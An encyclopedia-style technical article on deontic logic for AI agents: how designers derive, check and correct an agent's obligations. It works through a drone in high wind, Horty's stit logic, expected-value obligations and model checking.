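# Automated reasoning about what an agent ought to do, and how to correct a policy that falls short

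## Agents, policies and the logic of obligation

Automated reasoning about obligation is a part of artificial intelligence that deals with what an artificial agent ought to do. Designers use it to work out an agent's duties, find where those duties clash with each other or with the agent's behaviour, and change the behaviour to remove the clash. It combines the older subjects of deontic logic, which studies what follows from statements of obligation, permission and prohibition, and planning under uncertainty, which studies how to choose actions when outcomes depend partly on chance.

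The philosopher Ernst Mally built an early system of deontic logic in 1926, but it implied that whatever ought to be the case already is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 paper established the subject as a relative of the logic of necessity and possibility. Most of the many deontic logics that followed had neither a model of a machine that acts nor an algorithm for checking such a machine. Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas of Oregon State University set out to provide both for self-driving cars in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which treats a vehicle's obligations as something an engineer can specify and verify separately from the vehicle's task.

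### A drone in high wind

*Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha, 2024) describes a drone that must carry biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. The city is a grid, and in every cell the drone can try to move up, down, left or right. Because of strong wind, it moves in the direction it chose 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. The hospital is worth 10 points, and every other cell subtracts 1. A drone that only maximizes points will take the shortest route, which crosses a children's playground, where an accidental spill would be especially bad.

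The grid is a small Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here, cells), the actions $A(s)$ open to the agent in each state $s$, a probability $T(s,a,s')$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$, and a reward $R(s)$ for entering $s$. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add labels that mark which basic facts hold in each state, such as "playground" or "hospital", so that logical formulas can refer to them.

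The process is "Markov" because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, whatever path led there (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). This matters for norms (statements that something is obligatory, permitted or forbidden) that depend on past events. If the drone should act differently after it has flown over the playground, the state has to record that it did, because the drone's policy selects actions using only the current state.

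A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Once the designer fixes a policy, the agent has no choices left, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities of moving from one to the next. We can then calculate the probability of any course of events.

To compare policies, the designer adds up the rewards each one can expect:

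$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, the expectation averages over the random outcomes when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the hospital's 10 points count once, on arrival, and we ignore the wind for now, a route that arrives after five moves receives a reward of $-1$ in each of the five cells before the hospital. Its value is $-(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) + 10 \times 0.590$, or about 1.81. A nine-move detour has a value of about $-2.25$, so the drone takes the shorter route over the playground.

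An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy, in every state at once. It isn't obvious that such a thing exists, since one policy might be better from the east of the city and another from the west. But for a finite MDP with discounting it always does, and Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, note that the agent would gain nothing from consulting its whole history instead of its current state. The best achievable values $V^*$ satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

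$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s')$$

For the action "up", the sum is 0.7 times the value of the cell above plus 0.1 times the value of each of the other three neighbours. An algorithm can start from a guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly to converge to $V^*$. In each cell, the optimal policy then takes an action that attains the maximum.

In the windless sum above, a penalty for entering the playground would make the drone take the detour if the penalty's discounted size were above 4.06. With wind, the drone will accept some chance of entering in exchange for some points, and the designer learns how large that chance is only after solving the whole problem. Makarova and Abbas therefore separate the mission, which the reward encodes, from the norms on how the agent may carry it out. Their example is a home-care robot that gives medication reminders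 and helps with the shower and breakfast. The quickest order may violate the expectation that breakfast usually follows the shower and medication follows breakfast, except on fasting days. A designer could try to write all that into a reward, and a penalty might work well for a single playground. The case for a separate language of norms gets stronger as the norms multiply and somebody has to read them.

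### Obligation, permission, prohibition

Deontic logic needs only one basic operator, $O$, where $O A$ means "it is obligatory that $A$". Something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory, $O \neg A$, and permitted when its opposite is not, $\neg O \neg A$. A ban on entering the playground is a duty to stay out of it, and the drone may fly over the river if it has no duty to keep away from it. This is a weak sense of permission, since it requires only the absence of a duty to the contrary. With these definitions, a program that handles obligations can also handle prohibitions and permissions without additional operators.

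The benchmark system is standard deontic logic. It relates the actual world to a set of ideal worlds, in which nobody breaks any duty that holds in the actual world. "$A$ is obligatory" means that $A$ is true in all the ideal worlds, "$A$ is permitted" that it is true in at least one, and "$A$ is forbidden" that it is true in none. The system also assumes that there is always at least one ideal world. If $O A$ and $O \neg A$ both held, $A$ would have to be both true and false in that world, which is impossible. The logic therefore contains the principle $O A \rightarrow \neg O \neg A$, which means that $A$ and $\neg A$ can't both be obligatory.

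One complaint about standard deontic logic is that it treats conflicting obligations as a contradiction. In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Sartre's dilemma, a person has promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. People do make such promises, and they seem to owe something to both friends. A second complaint is that the logic proves too many obligations. Whatever follows from an obligatory thing is also true in all the ideal worlds, so a duty to mail a letter implies a "duty" to mail it or burn it. Philosophers know this as Ross's paradox, after Alf Ross. It is also a practical problem for engineers, because a program that lists an agent's obligations will include many irrelevant ones. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built such a program in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), and they had to add a procedure that learns which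 obligations a designer finds interesting.

### Why a duty is not a necessity

Engineers already have logics for checking machines, but these are logics of necessity, and they can't be used for obligation just by reading $\Box$ as "obligatory" instead of "necessary". The ordinary logic of necessity contains the rule $\Box A \rightarrow A$, meaning that whatever is necessary is true. With $\Box$ read as "obligatory", the rule implies that if a drone ought to stay out of a playground, it does stay out. This is false, because a gust of wind could blow the drone in.

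Under this reading, the false rule also makes "the drone ought to stay out, and it didn't" a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The logic would then support every possible instruction about what to do next, making it useless for advice after a breach. Standard deontic logic avoids this contradiction by dropping the rule, since it doesn't require the actual world to be among its own ideal worlds. It still has trouble with duties that arise from a breach, as Roderick Chisholm's puzzle shows.

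Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the example of a car to show that a suitable logic must distinguish four statements, no two of which are equivalent. "The car *will* change lanes" is true whether it does so by its own action or by skidding. "The car *can* change lanes" doesn't imply that it will. "The car *sees to it* that it changes lanes" means that its own choice guarantees the change. "The car *ought* to change lanes" can be true even if the car fails to do so.

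### Stating a norm about the future

A norm needs content, and for an agent that acts over time the content is usually about a course of events. Linear temporal logic, LTL, describes a single such course. Its operators are "always" ($G$), "eventually" ($F$), "next" ($X$) and "until" ($U$). The formula

$$G\, \neg \mathit{playground}$$

is true of a flight if the drone is outside the playground now and at every later step. "Eventually" suits duties to get something done, and *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* splits norms along this line: the 2024 paper represents prohibitions as conditions to maintain at all times ("don't empty the apple orchard") and obligations as goals to achieve within a set time ("pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps").

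The LTL formula $G\,\neg \mathit{playground}$ is by itself too strong a requirement for the drone, because no policy can guarantee it. Whatever action the drone takes, the wind carries it in any given direction with a probability of at least 0.1. If the playground lies four moves from the start, the drone has at least a $0.1^4$ chance, or one in ten thousand, of drifting straight into it under every policy.

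Probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, puts a bound on the chance instead:

$$P_{\ge 0.75}\,[\,G\, \neg \mathit{playground}\,]$$

In words, the probability that the drone never enters the playground must be at least 0.75, so the probability that it ever enters is at most 0.25. Abbas and colleagues use this requirement. It is weaker than "never", but it still rules out some routes. A route with three moves that each carry a 10% risk of a gust into the playground fails, because the chance of coming through all three is $0.9^3$, or 0.729. A threshold of 0.75 may seem low for a children's playground, which raises the question of where any such number comes from. Makarova and Abbas reply that engineers often take thresholds from the failure rates of a system's components and from a wider argument about what risk is acceptable. Somebody still has to make the ethical judgement, but as part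 of the safety case.

A PCTL formula has a definite truth value once a policy is in place, because the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. A policy is feasible for a formula if the formula holds from the starting state of that chain. Without a policy, the probability in question can only be given as a range, from the lowest that any policy produces to the highest. The same notation has a different meaning in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022), who evaluated PCTL on MDPs whose policy is unknown. There, a lower bound means that *every* policy must reach it, so one policy that falls short makes the drone's formula false, even if another policy would satisfy it.

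Neither logic contains an "ought". If the drone takes the shortest route and the PCTL formula comes out false, that is a fact about where the drone flies, and nothing in PCTL marks it as a failing. The deontic operator has to go in front:

$$O\,\big(P_{\ge 0.75}\,[\,G\, \neg \mathit{playground}\,]\big)$$

This can be true while the formula inside it is false. Most of the work on automated obligation lives in that gap.

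### Three things called conflict

Writers on this subject use the word "conflict" for situations that call for quite different repairs.

In a norm conflict proper, an agent cannot satisfy all the norms that apply to it. Suppose the hospital adds a second demand, that the drone arrive within ten moves with a probability of at least 0.9. One policy may meet the deadline and another may keep the drone out of the playground, but no policy may do both. This conflict is indirect because neither demand is the negation of the other, so it can be found only by checking the map. Norm conflicts are usually resolved by ranking the norms. A parent who has agreed to meet somebody for lunch but has to take a choking child to hospital knows that the child comes first. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) applies the same idea by defining a normative system as a set of norms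 with a priority relation for settling conflicts.

A violation occurs when an agent's behaviour conflicts with a norm. The drone ought to stay out with a probability of 0.75, and a feasible policy would achieve this, yet the drone follows the shortest route. Abbas and colleagues describe the situation as a moral conflict between quick delivery and the safety of third parties, but quick delivery is the mission here, not a second norm. Nothing is wrong with the norms, so the repair is to change the policy.

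A norm can also be impossible to satisfy even when it conflicts with no other norm. "Stay out with probability 1" is an example, by the gust argument above. A program can detect the problem by computing the highest probability that any policy attains and comparing it with the threshold. If the maximum is below the threshold, no change of policy will help, so the designer has to lower the threshold or alter the drone's surroundings. Many philosophers would say that no obligation existed, on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which some deontic logics include as a theorem. A designer who has to follow a regulation may not be able to dismiss the obligation this way, since the regulation's text does not change when wind makes compliance impossible.

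### Deriving, detecting, correcting

The designer's work thus consists of deriving what the agent ought to do, detecting conflicts and violations, and correcting the policy. The later steps depend on where the obligations come from.

Obligations can be derived from several sources, one of which is values. The logic that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced in 2022 computes obligations from the same quantities that define an optimal policy. Roughly, the agent ought to ensure whatever all of its best actions guarantee. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) takes a similar approach for several agents with incomplete information. An action is obligatory if it maximises expected "deontic value", which combines how desirable the outcomes are with how likely they are.

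Written norms are the other main source. The designer starts from a rule set and has a program derive the consequences. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, translated standard deontic logic into a form that an existing theorem prover accepts, and used it to test whether a rule set is consistent. Their test examples were tiny, but real rule sets can be too large for anyone to spot an inconsistency by eye. Obligations can also come from examples. Scheutz and Little, computer scientists at Tufts University, have an agent learn from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in each state.

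The source of an agent's obligations affects which conflicts can arise. Written norms can contradict each other, but obligations that a program computes from a single scale of values cannot, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove for their logic. The competing considerations still exist, but whoever set the values has already weighed them.

If the drone's duties come from its mission reward, the optimal policy fulfils them by definition, even if it takes the shortest route across the playground. A duty to keep out must therefore come from somewhere else. Makarova and Abbas distinguish the explicit reward, which encodes the mission, from an implicit reward that belongs to the obligation. The designer states the obligation as a formula and never writes the implicit reward down as numbers.

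## Deriving obligations from choices and their values

An implicit reward is useful only if obligations can be derived from values. Roughly, an agent ought to ensure whatever all of its best actions guarantee, but "guarantee" and "best" need exact definitions. The philosopher John Horty defined both in *Agency and deontic logic* (2001) by combining deontic logic with a theory of choice in branching time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later adapted his definitions to agents that know the probabilities they face.

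### A tree of possible futures

Horty's models are trees. Each node is a moment at which the agent may have a choice, and the tree branches only towards the future, since every moment has a single past. A history is one complete branch. The many histories that pass through the present moment $m$ form the set $H_m$. A statement about the future is true or false only relative to a moment and a history together, written $m/h$. "The drone reaches the hospital" is true now on the histories in which it arrives and false on the others.

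An action is also a set of histories, namely those that remain possible once the agent has taken it. When the drone tries to move up, the wind may still push it left, right or down, so the action "up" contains histories that begin with a move in each of the four directions. The actions open to an agent $\alpha$ at $m$ divide $H_m$ into sets that don't overlap, and $\mathit{Choice}^m_\alpha$ is the collection of these sets. Makarova and Abbas list two constraints on the division. First, if two histories share a later moment, they belong to the same action now, because an agent can't yet choose between histories that separate only later. Second, the choices of different agents must be independent, meaning that whichever action each agent picks, at least one history belongs to all the picked actions.

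Let $|A|_m$ be the set of histories through $m$ on which $A$ is true. An action $K$ guarantees $A$ if every history in $K$ belongs to $|A|_m$. An agent "sees to it that" $A$ (the phrase that gives stit logic its name) if the action it takes guarantees $A$:

$$m/h \models [\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A] \iff \mathit{Choice}^m_\alpha(h) \subseteq |A|_m$$

Here $\mathit{Choice}^m_\alpha(h)$ is the action that contains $h$, and the "c" stands for the logician Brian Chellas. A car that skids into the next lane fails this test, because its action also contained histories without a skid.

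Under this definition, every agent always sees to it that two plus two is four, because whatever is true on all histories is true on all the histories in any action. Horty's second operator, the "deliberative" $\mathit{dstit}$, avoids this odd result by also requiring that $A$ be false on at least one history through $m$. An agent then deliberately ensures a collision only if it had another action that left open a future without one, which is closer to what people mean when they blame a driver.

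### Comparing actions without probabilities

To define "best", Horty assigns each history a number $\mathit{Value}(h)$, which is the same for all agents. Horty argues, in the book and in an earlier paper, *Agency and obligation*, that an agent is not necessarily obliged to do what it does in the best history, because what ought to be the case can differ from what an agent ought to do. Suppose a short route runs along the edge of the playground, where a spill would be a disaster. The best history may still be one in which the drone takes the short route and no gust blows. It would be good if that happened, but it doesn't follow that the drone ought to take the short route, because the same action also contains the histories in which a gust blows.

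So Horty compares whole actions, in the way that decision theorists compare options under uncertainty. Let $S$ be one possible combination of choices by all the other agents. Then action $K'$ is at least as good as $K$ if it does at least as well against every such combination:

$$K \preceq K' \iff \mathit{Value}(h) \le \mathit{Value}(h') \ \text{ for every } S,\ h \in K \cap S,\ h' \in K' \cap S$$

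$K'$ dominates $K$ if this holds and the reverse doesn't. The test is demanding, since the worst outcome of $K'$ has to match the best outcome of $K$ against the same behaviour by others. The dominance ought then requires whatever every undominated action guarantees:

$$m/h \models \odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A] \iff K \subseteq |A|_m \ \text{ for every undominated } K \in \mathit{Choice}^m_\alpha$$

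Obligations derived this way can require very little, as an example in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) shows. Two cyclists, Jade and Kai, ride towards each other on a two-lane road in Britain. Each can keep left or right, and they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Suppose a safe pass has value 1 and a collision has value 0. If Kai keeps left, Jade does better on the left, and if Kai keeps right, she does better on the right. Neither action dominates the other, so Jade ought to ensure only what both actions guarantee. She has no duty to keep left, or even to avoid a collision, since neither action guarantees a safe pass. The same is true of Kai, so the two can crash without either violating an obligation.

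Horty also defines obligations for groups, whose actions are combinations of their members' choices. The best joint actions for Jade and Kai are left-left and right-right, and both avoid a crash, so the pair does have an obligation to avoid one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas needed a group obligation for a similar reason in 2021, when they were formalizing Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. One of the rules is that right of way is given, never taken. If every car obeys this rule and none gives way, traffic stops, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added an obligation on all the cars as a group to give the right of way to one of them.

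A designer could make "keep left" a dominance obligation for Jade, but only by choosing strange values. Keeping left would have to be at least as good as keeping right even when Kai is on the wrong side, so a collision would have to be worth at least as much as a safe pass on the right. Lyon and van Berkel avoid this problem with models that leave out values and instead mark some choices as ideal for each agent. These marks can follow traffic law. They had shown earlier that Horty's value-based models can be turned into equivalent models of this kind. The principles of the logic therefore don't depend on numbers, although an engineer who wants to derive obligations from a reward still needs them.

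### Adding probabilities

An engineer usually knows more than which outcomes are possible. If Kai keeps left 95% of the time, then keeping left is worth 0.95 to Jade and keeping right is worth 0.05. In 2022 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced dominance with expected value, in a logic they named Expected Act Utilitarianism. It gives each action a quality, $Q(K)$. If no later choice makes a difference to the value, the quality is the average value of the histories in $K$, weighted by their probabilities:

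$$Q(K) = \sum_{h \in K} \mathit{Value}(h)\, Pr(h \mid m)$$

Otherwise the definition looks one step ahead and applies itself again:

$$Q(K) = \sum_{m'} Pr(m' \mid m) \max_{K' \in \mathit{Choice}^{m'}_\alpha} Q(K')$$

The sum covers the moments $m'$ that $K$ can lead to next, and the value of each is the quality of the best action available there. An action is optimal if no other action at the same moment has higher quality. The expected ought, $\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A]$, is true if every optimal action guarantees $A$.

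Jade now has a duty to keep left. She also has a duty to ensure that the probability of a collision is at most 0.05, which her choice does guarantee. But her duties now depend on a forecast. In a town where most cyclists ride on the right, the same calculation would oblige her to ride on the right, whatever the law says. Expected value can also oblige an agent to accept a small chance of disaster in return for a gain, if the gain is likely enough and the designer hasn't given the disaster a low enough value. Dominance never does this when a safe action is available, because the disastrous history prevents the risky action from dominating the safe one.

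### A tree with five histories

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) illustrates the definitions with a small tree. At the first moment, $m$, the agent chooses between $K_1$ and $K_2$. If it takes $K_2$, chance determines everything that follows. If it takes $K_1$, it is certain to reach a second moment, $m'$, where it chooses between $K_3$ and $K_4$. The letters $A$, $B$, $H$ and $T$ stand for facts that hold on some histories.

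| History | Choices | Probability after those choices | Facts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $K_1$, then $K_3$ | 1 | $A$ | 7 |
| $h_2$ | $K_1$, then $K_4$ | 0.7 | $B$, $H$ | 8 |
| $h_3$ | $K_1$, then $K_4$ | 0.3 | $B$, $T$ | 4 |
| $h_4$ | $K_2$ | 0.5 | $B$, $H$ | 10 |
| $h_5$ | $K_2$ | 0.5 | $B$, $T$ | 5 |

The calculation starts from the end of the tree. At $m'$, $K_3$ is worth 7 and $K_4$ is worth $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 4 = 6.8$. At $m$,

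$$Q(K_1) = 1 \times \max(7,\ 6.8) = 7, \qquad Q(K_2) = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5$$

$K_2$ is therefore the only optimal action. $B$ is true on both of its histories, so the agent ought to ensure $B$. The agent has no duty to ensure $H$, which is false on $h_5$, but it ought to ensure that $H$ has a probability of at least 0.5.

Under the dominance ought, the same tree yields only a trivial obligation. $K_2$ doesn't dominate $K_1$, because 5 is less than 8, and $K_1$ doesn't dominate $K_2$, because 4 is less than 10. Both are therefore undominated, and they both guarantee only "$A$ or $B$", which is true on every history.

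The agent ought to ensure $B$ because $B$ comes with the best action. This doesn't imply that $B$ is valuable, since $B$ also holds on $h_3$, the worst history in the tree. If the agent takes $K_1$ after all, $K_3$ becomes the best action at $m'$, so the agent ought to ensure $A$ there, even though $K_4$ would still bring about $B$. A reader who sees "the agent ought to ensure $B$" in a program's output can't tell from that line alone whether $B$ is the purpose of the action or a by-product.

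### Having an obligation and meeting it

The expected ought depends on the moment and is the same on every history through that moment. "The agent ought to ensure $B$" is therefore true at $m$ whatever the agent goes on to do, but whether the agent meets the obligation depends on what it does. On $h_4$ and $h_5$ it takes $K_2$ and sees to it that $B$. On $h_1$ it takes $K_1$ and then $K_3$, and $B$ never comes about, so the agent violates an obligation that is still true when it does so. On $h_2$, $B$ comes about, but $K_1$ doesn't guarantee it, so at $m$ the agent doesn't see to it that $B$.

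For Makarova and Abbas, an agent trained on rewards has an obligation if its optimal policy would satisfy the formula inside the "ought", and it meets the obligation if it acts optimally. A violation therefore requires some mismatch, such as a policy that training left suboptimal or an obligation that came from somewhere other than the reward.

### From a Markov decision process to a tree

Horty's definitions apply to trees, so designers have to unroll their MDPs into trees to use them. The starting state becomes the root, and every later visit to a state becomes a new moment, so a cell the drone enters three times appears as three moments on the same history. The transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ becomes the probability of moving from one moment to the next. The value of a history is its discounted sum of rewards.

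With those values, the quality of an action becomes

$$Q(K) = \sum_{m'} Pr(m' \mid m)\Big(R(m') + \gamma \max_{K'} Q(K')\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is $V^*$, the best achievable value, for the state at $m'$. An action in the tree is therefore optimal exactly when the matching action in the MDP is optimal in Bellman's sense. This equivalence is the main technical link between the two subjects. The tree defines what an obligation means, but a program can check the obligation by running ordinary planning algorithms on the MDP, without building the tree. The tree can be very large. The drone has four actions with up to four outcomes each, so its tree can have 16 branches at every moment and just over a million moments after five moves.

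Two details make the match exact. First, a single infinite history can have probability zero, as when a drone flies forever and chance intervenes at every step, so a sum over histories may make no sense. Makarova and Abbas therefore assign probabilities to sets of histories that share the same beginning. Second, the past doesn't change the ranking of the histories that are still open, because rewards already received add the same amount to each and discounting shrinks the rest by a common factor. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proved in 2021 that, under the dominance ought, an agent therefore has the same obligations in a state no matter when it arrives, provided that values are discounted sums or long-run averages.

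### Obligations of a whole policy

The expected ought can fail to give an agent a duty to ensure something that its best plan would bring about, which matters for agents with policies. Suppose $h_1$ is worth 10 instead of 7. Then $Q(K_1) = \max(10,\ 6.8) = 10$, which is more than 7.5, and the best plan is $K_1$ followed by $K_3$. That plan is certain to lead to $h_1$, where $A$ is true. The agent still has no duty at $m$ to ensure $A$, because $A$ would have to be true on every history in $K_1$. It is false on $h_2$ and $h_3$, which the agent can reach only by choosing badly at $m'$. The definition assumes good later choices when ranking $K_1$ but allows for bad ones when determining what $K_1$ guarantees.

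This makes the momentary ought nearly useless for reasoning about the drone's route. Even if "up" is the best first move, in some of the histories in "up" the drone later turns round and deliberately heads for the playground. A duty to stay out of the playground with probability at least 0.75 would have to hold whatever the drone decided afterwards.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added a strategic ought, following Horty. Let $H_{m,\pi}$ be the histories that can still happen if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from $m$ onwards. A policy is optimal if it picks an optimal action at every moment, and

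$$m/h \models \otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{s\text{-}stit}: A] \iff H_{m,\pi} \subseteq |A|_m \ \text{ for every optimal } \pi$$

When $h_1$ is worth 10, the optimal policy leaves only $h_1$ open, and the agent has a strategic duty to ensure $A$. When $h_1$ is worth 7, the optimal policy takes $K_2$, and the strategic duty is to ensure $B$, as before. The duty switches at exactly 7.5, where both plans are optimal and neither duty exists. The agent ought to ensure $B$ if $h_1$ is worth 7.49 and $A$ if it is worth 7.51, so a designer who isn't sure of the values to within a few hundredths should treat either answer with some suspicion.

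The strategic ought also implies a position in an old dispute in ethics between "possibilists" and "actualists". Suppose $h_1$ is worth 10, but the agent is flawed and would choose $K_4$ once at $m'$. Possibilists hold that the agent ought to take $K_1$, because it could then choose $K_3$. Actualists hold that it ought to take $K_2$, which is worth 7.5, because $K_1$ would be worth only 6.8 given what the agent would do next. The chapter *Strategic Oughts* in Horty's book (2001) uses the strategic operator to analyze this debate. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's approach is possibilist because the formula for $Q(K)$ uses a maximum. That is reasonable for an agent that will always follow its optimal policy. It is less safe for an agent whose training left it prone to bad choices in rarely visited states, since an obligation to start the best plan may then lead to a worse outcome than the second-best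 plan would.

### Principles that always hold

Some principles hold in every model, whatever the values. One is that "ought" implies "can". With $\Diamond$ for "on at least one history through this moment", Lyon and van Berkel's version amounts to:

$$\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A] \rightarrow \Diamond[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A]$$

With finitely many actions, at least one is optimal. The obligation requires every optimal action to guarantee $A$, so the agent has an available action that guarantees $A$.

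Here "can" has the strict sense of "can guarantee". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalized the rule "do not hit someone from behind" as a duty to ensure that no such collision happens. If a rear-end collision becomes inevitable, the duty lapses. They count this as an advantage because the car's objectives update automatically. But no single action can guarantee a long drive without collisions either, so the rule requires too much even in ordinary traffic. Their alternative is a duty to refrain, under which the car ought to ensure that it doesn't *deliberately* ensure a collision. This duty still holds when a crash is inevitable, since nobody can deliberately ensure something that would happen anyway.

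Another principle is agglomeration. If an agent ought to ensure $A$ and ought to ensure $B$, it ought to ensure both:

$$\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A] \wedge \otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: B] \rightarrow \otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A \wedge B]$$

If every optimal action guarantees $A$ and every optimal action guarantees $B$, then every optimal action guarantees their conjunction, and the converse also holds. Designers need to be careful when $A$ and $B$ contain probabilities. A duty to avoid the playground and a duty to arrive on time, each with a probability of at least 0.9, combine into a duty to meet both bounds, but the probability of doing both on the same flight may be as low as 0.8. An agent with ten duties of this kind could meet every bound and still fail at one or more of the ten tasks on every flight.

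### Can obligations conflict?

"Ought implies can" and agglomeration together explain why an agent's computed obligations never contradict each other:

$$\neg\big(\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A] \wedge \otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: \neg A]\big)$$

If an agent had both duties, agglomeration would give it a duty to ensure "$A$ and not $A$", and some available action would have to guarantee a contradiction. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also prove the result for two agents, so $\alpha$ cannot have a duty to ensure $A$ while $\beta$ has a duty to ensure $\neg A$.

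The proof of the two-agent result doesn't use the value function that all the agents share. If $\alpha$ ought to ensure $A$, then $\alpha$ has an action that guarantees $A$ whatever anybody else does. If $\beta$ ought to ensure $\neg A$, then $\beta$ likewise has an action that guarantees $\neg A$. Because choices are independent, some history belongs to both actions, and on that history $A$ would be both true and false. The argument also works in Lyon and van Berkel's models, where every agent has a separate set of ideal outcomes, so two robots whose owners want opposite things would still have no conflicting obligations.

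This raises doubt about how much the theorem establishes. Suppose a landlord's robot has the job of keeping a door shut and a tenant's robot has the job of keeping it open. Most people would say that their duties conflict. In this logic, at most one of them can have such a duty, because at most one can guarantee its result against the other. If they are equally strong, neither has it. Each may still have a duty to push as hard as it can, and those duties are formally compatible. The strict meaning of "can" therefore removes the conflict from the list of obligations, although the robots still work against each other.

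With a single agent, the value function does settle conflicts between obligations, but the result doesn't show that there was a conflict. Suppose that in Sartre's dilemma, keeping the promise to meet Jones is worth 10 and keeping the promise not to meet Jones is worth 9. The person ought to meet Jones and has no second obligation, so they have violated nothing and have no reason to apologize to the disappointed friend. If keeping either promise is worth 10, both actions are optimal and the person has no duty either way, just like someone who made no promises.

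I think the logic is useful to an agent that has to act, such as a drone in flight, because it resolves conflicts into one answer. But a person judging the agent's design can't see the conflict from that answer. A designer who wants to know whether the children's safety overrode the hospital's deadline has to look at the values, or write the two norms separately and test them against each other.

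### When the values are wrong

A badly chosen reward gives the agent bad "obligations". For instance, the drone's mission reward gives it a strategic duty to make crossing the playground likely, which is not a duty in the ordinary sense.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept that obligations are only as good as the values behind them, and they see this as the reason to have the logic. In their view, choosing a utility function already embeds ethical and social values in a machine, but in a form that is hard for people to read. Deriving the obligations makes those values explicit. They imagine a designer who confirms that a nurse robot has an obligation to help a patient eventually, but is surprised to find that it also has an obligation to speed away afterwards with a probability of at least 0.4. They also mention a self-driving car that is permitted to put other people at risk to reduce the risk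 to its passengers, which other drivers would want to know.

This is a good answer, but it changes what "ought" means. An obligation in this sense is a fact about what the agent must do to maximize its reward. The logic doesn't determine whether that is ethical, so a person has to judge this at the end by reading the list of derived obligations and objecting to any that are unacceptable.

Another objection is to using values at all. A reviewer of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that the book's main limitation may be its utilitarian emphasis. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reply that in their own logic, "utilitarian" refers only to the numbers assigned to histories and doesn't commit anyone to an ethical theory. They are partly right. A history includes what the agent does along the way, so a designer can subtract points for a lie as such, even a harmless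 one. But the penalty is finite, so a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh it, and even a small gain will if the chance of lying is low enough. A finite penalty therefore can't express the view that certain acts are wrong however much good they do.

By 2024 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas were also using the operator in the opposite direction. A design team receives an obligation as a requirement, writes a reward, and then checks whether the reward's optimal policy satisfies the obligation. If it doesn't, which can happen because the reward has to balance several demands, the team keeps the obligation and must change the policy. This is closer to the ordinary idea of a duty, because the standard comes from outside the agent, but it fits less easily with a logic that derives every duty from values. Makarova and Abbas also point out that trying to find a reward for a given obligation may become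 circular.

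## Checking by computer whether an agent has an obligation

To check a reward against an obligation, a program computes the agent's best actions and then tests whether they guarantee the formula inside the "ought". This test is a case of model checking, deciding by algorithm whether a model satisfies a formula. Engineers have had good tools for model checking for decades. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published obligation checkers in 2021, 2022 and 2024, all of which find the best actions themselves and use an existing tool for the test.

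### Comparing ranges of value

The 2021 checker handles the dominance ought, so it doesn't use probabilities. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model the agent as a "stit automaton", which has a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a weight on every transition. An action may have several possible outcomes, and the automaton doesn't specify how likely each one is. A separate rule combines the weights along a run into a single value, such as their discounted sum, their long-run average or the smallest weight. The smallest weight suits a car if each weight is the time to collision, because the value of a drive is then the shortest time to collision during it.

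For each action $K_n$ available at the start, the program builds a version of the automaton in which $K_n$ is the only possible first move and all later choices are open. It then computes the highest value $u_n$ and the lowest value $\ell_n$ of any run of that version. It discards $K_n$ if some other action's lowest value is greater than $u_n$. For each remaining action, the tool nuXmv checks whether every run that starts with it satisfies the formula. If any of these runs doesn't, the agent has no obligation to satisfy the formula.

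In the tree with five histories, $K_1$ has the interval $[4, 8]$ and $K_2$ has $[5, 10]$. The intervals overlap, so the program keeps both actions. If $h_5$ were worth 9 instead of 5, the interval for $K_2$ would be $[9, 10]$. The program would then discard $K_1$ and report that the agent ought to ensure $B$.

The time this takes is at most proportional to

$$2\sigma\big(|T| + c_\lambda + |T| \cdot 2^{|\phi|}\big)$$

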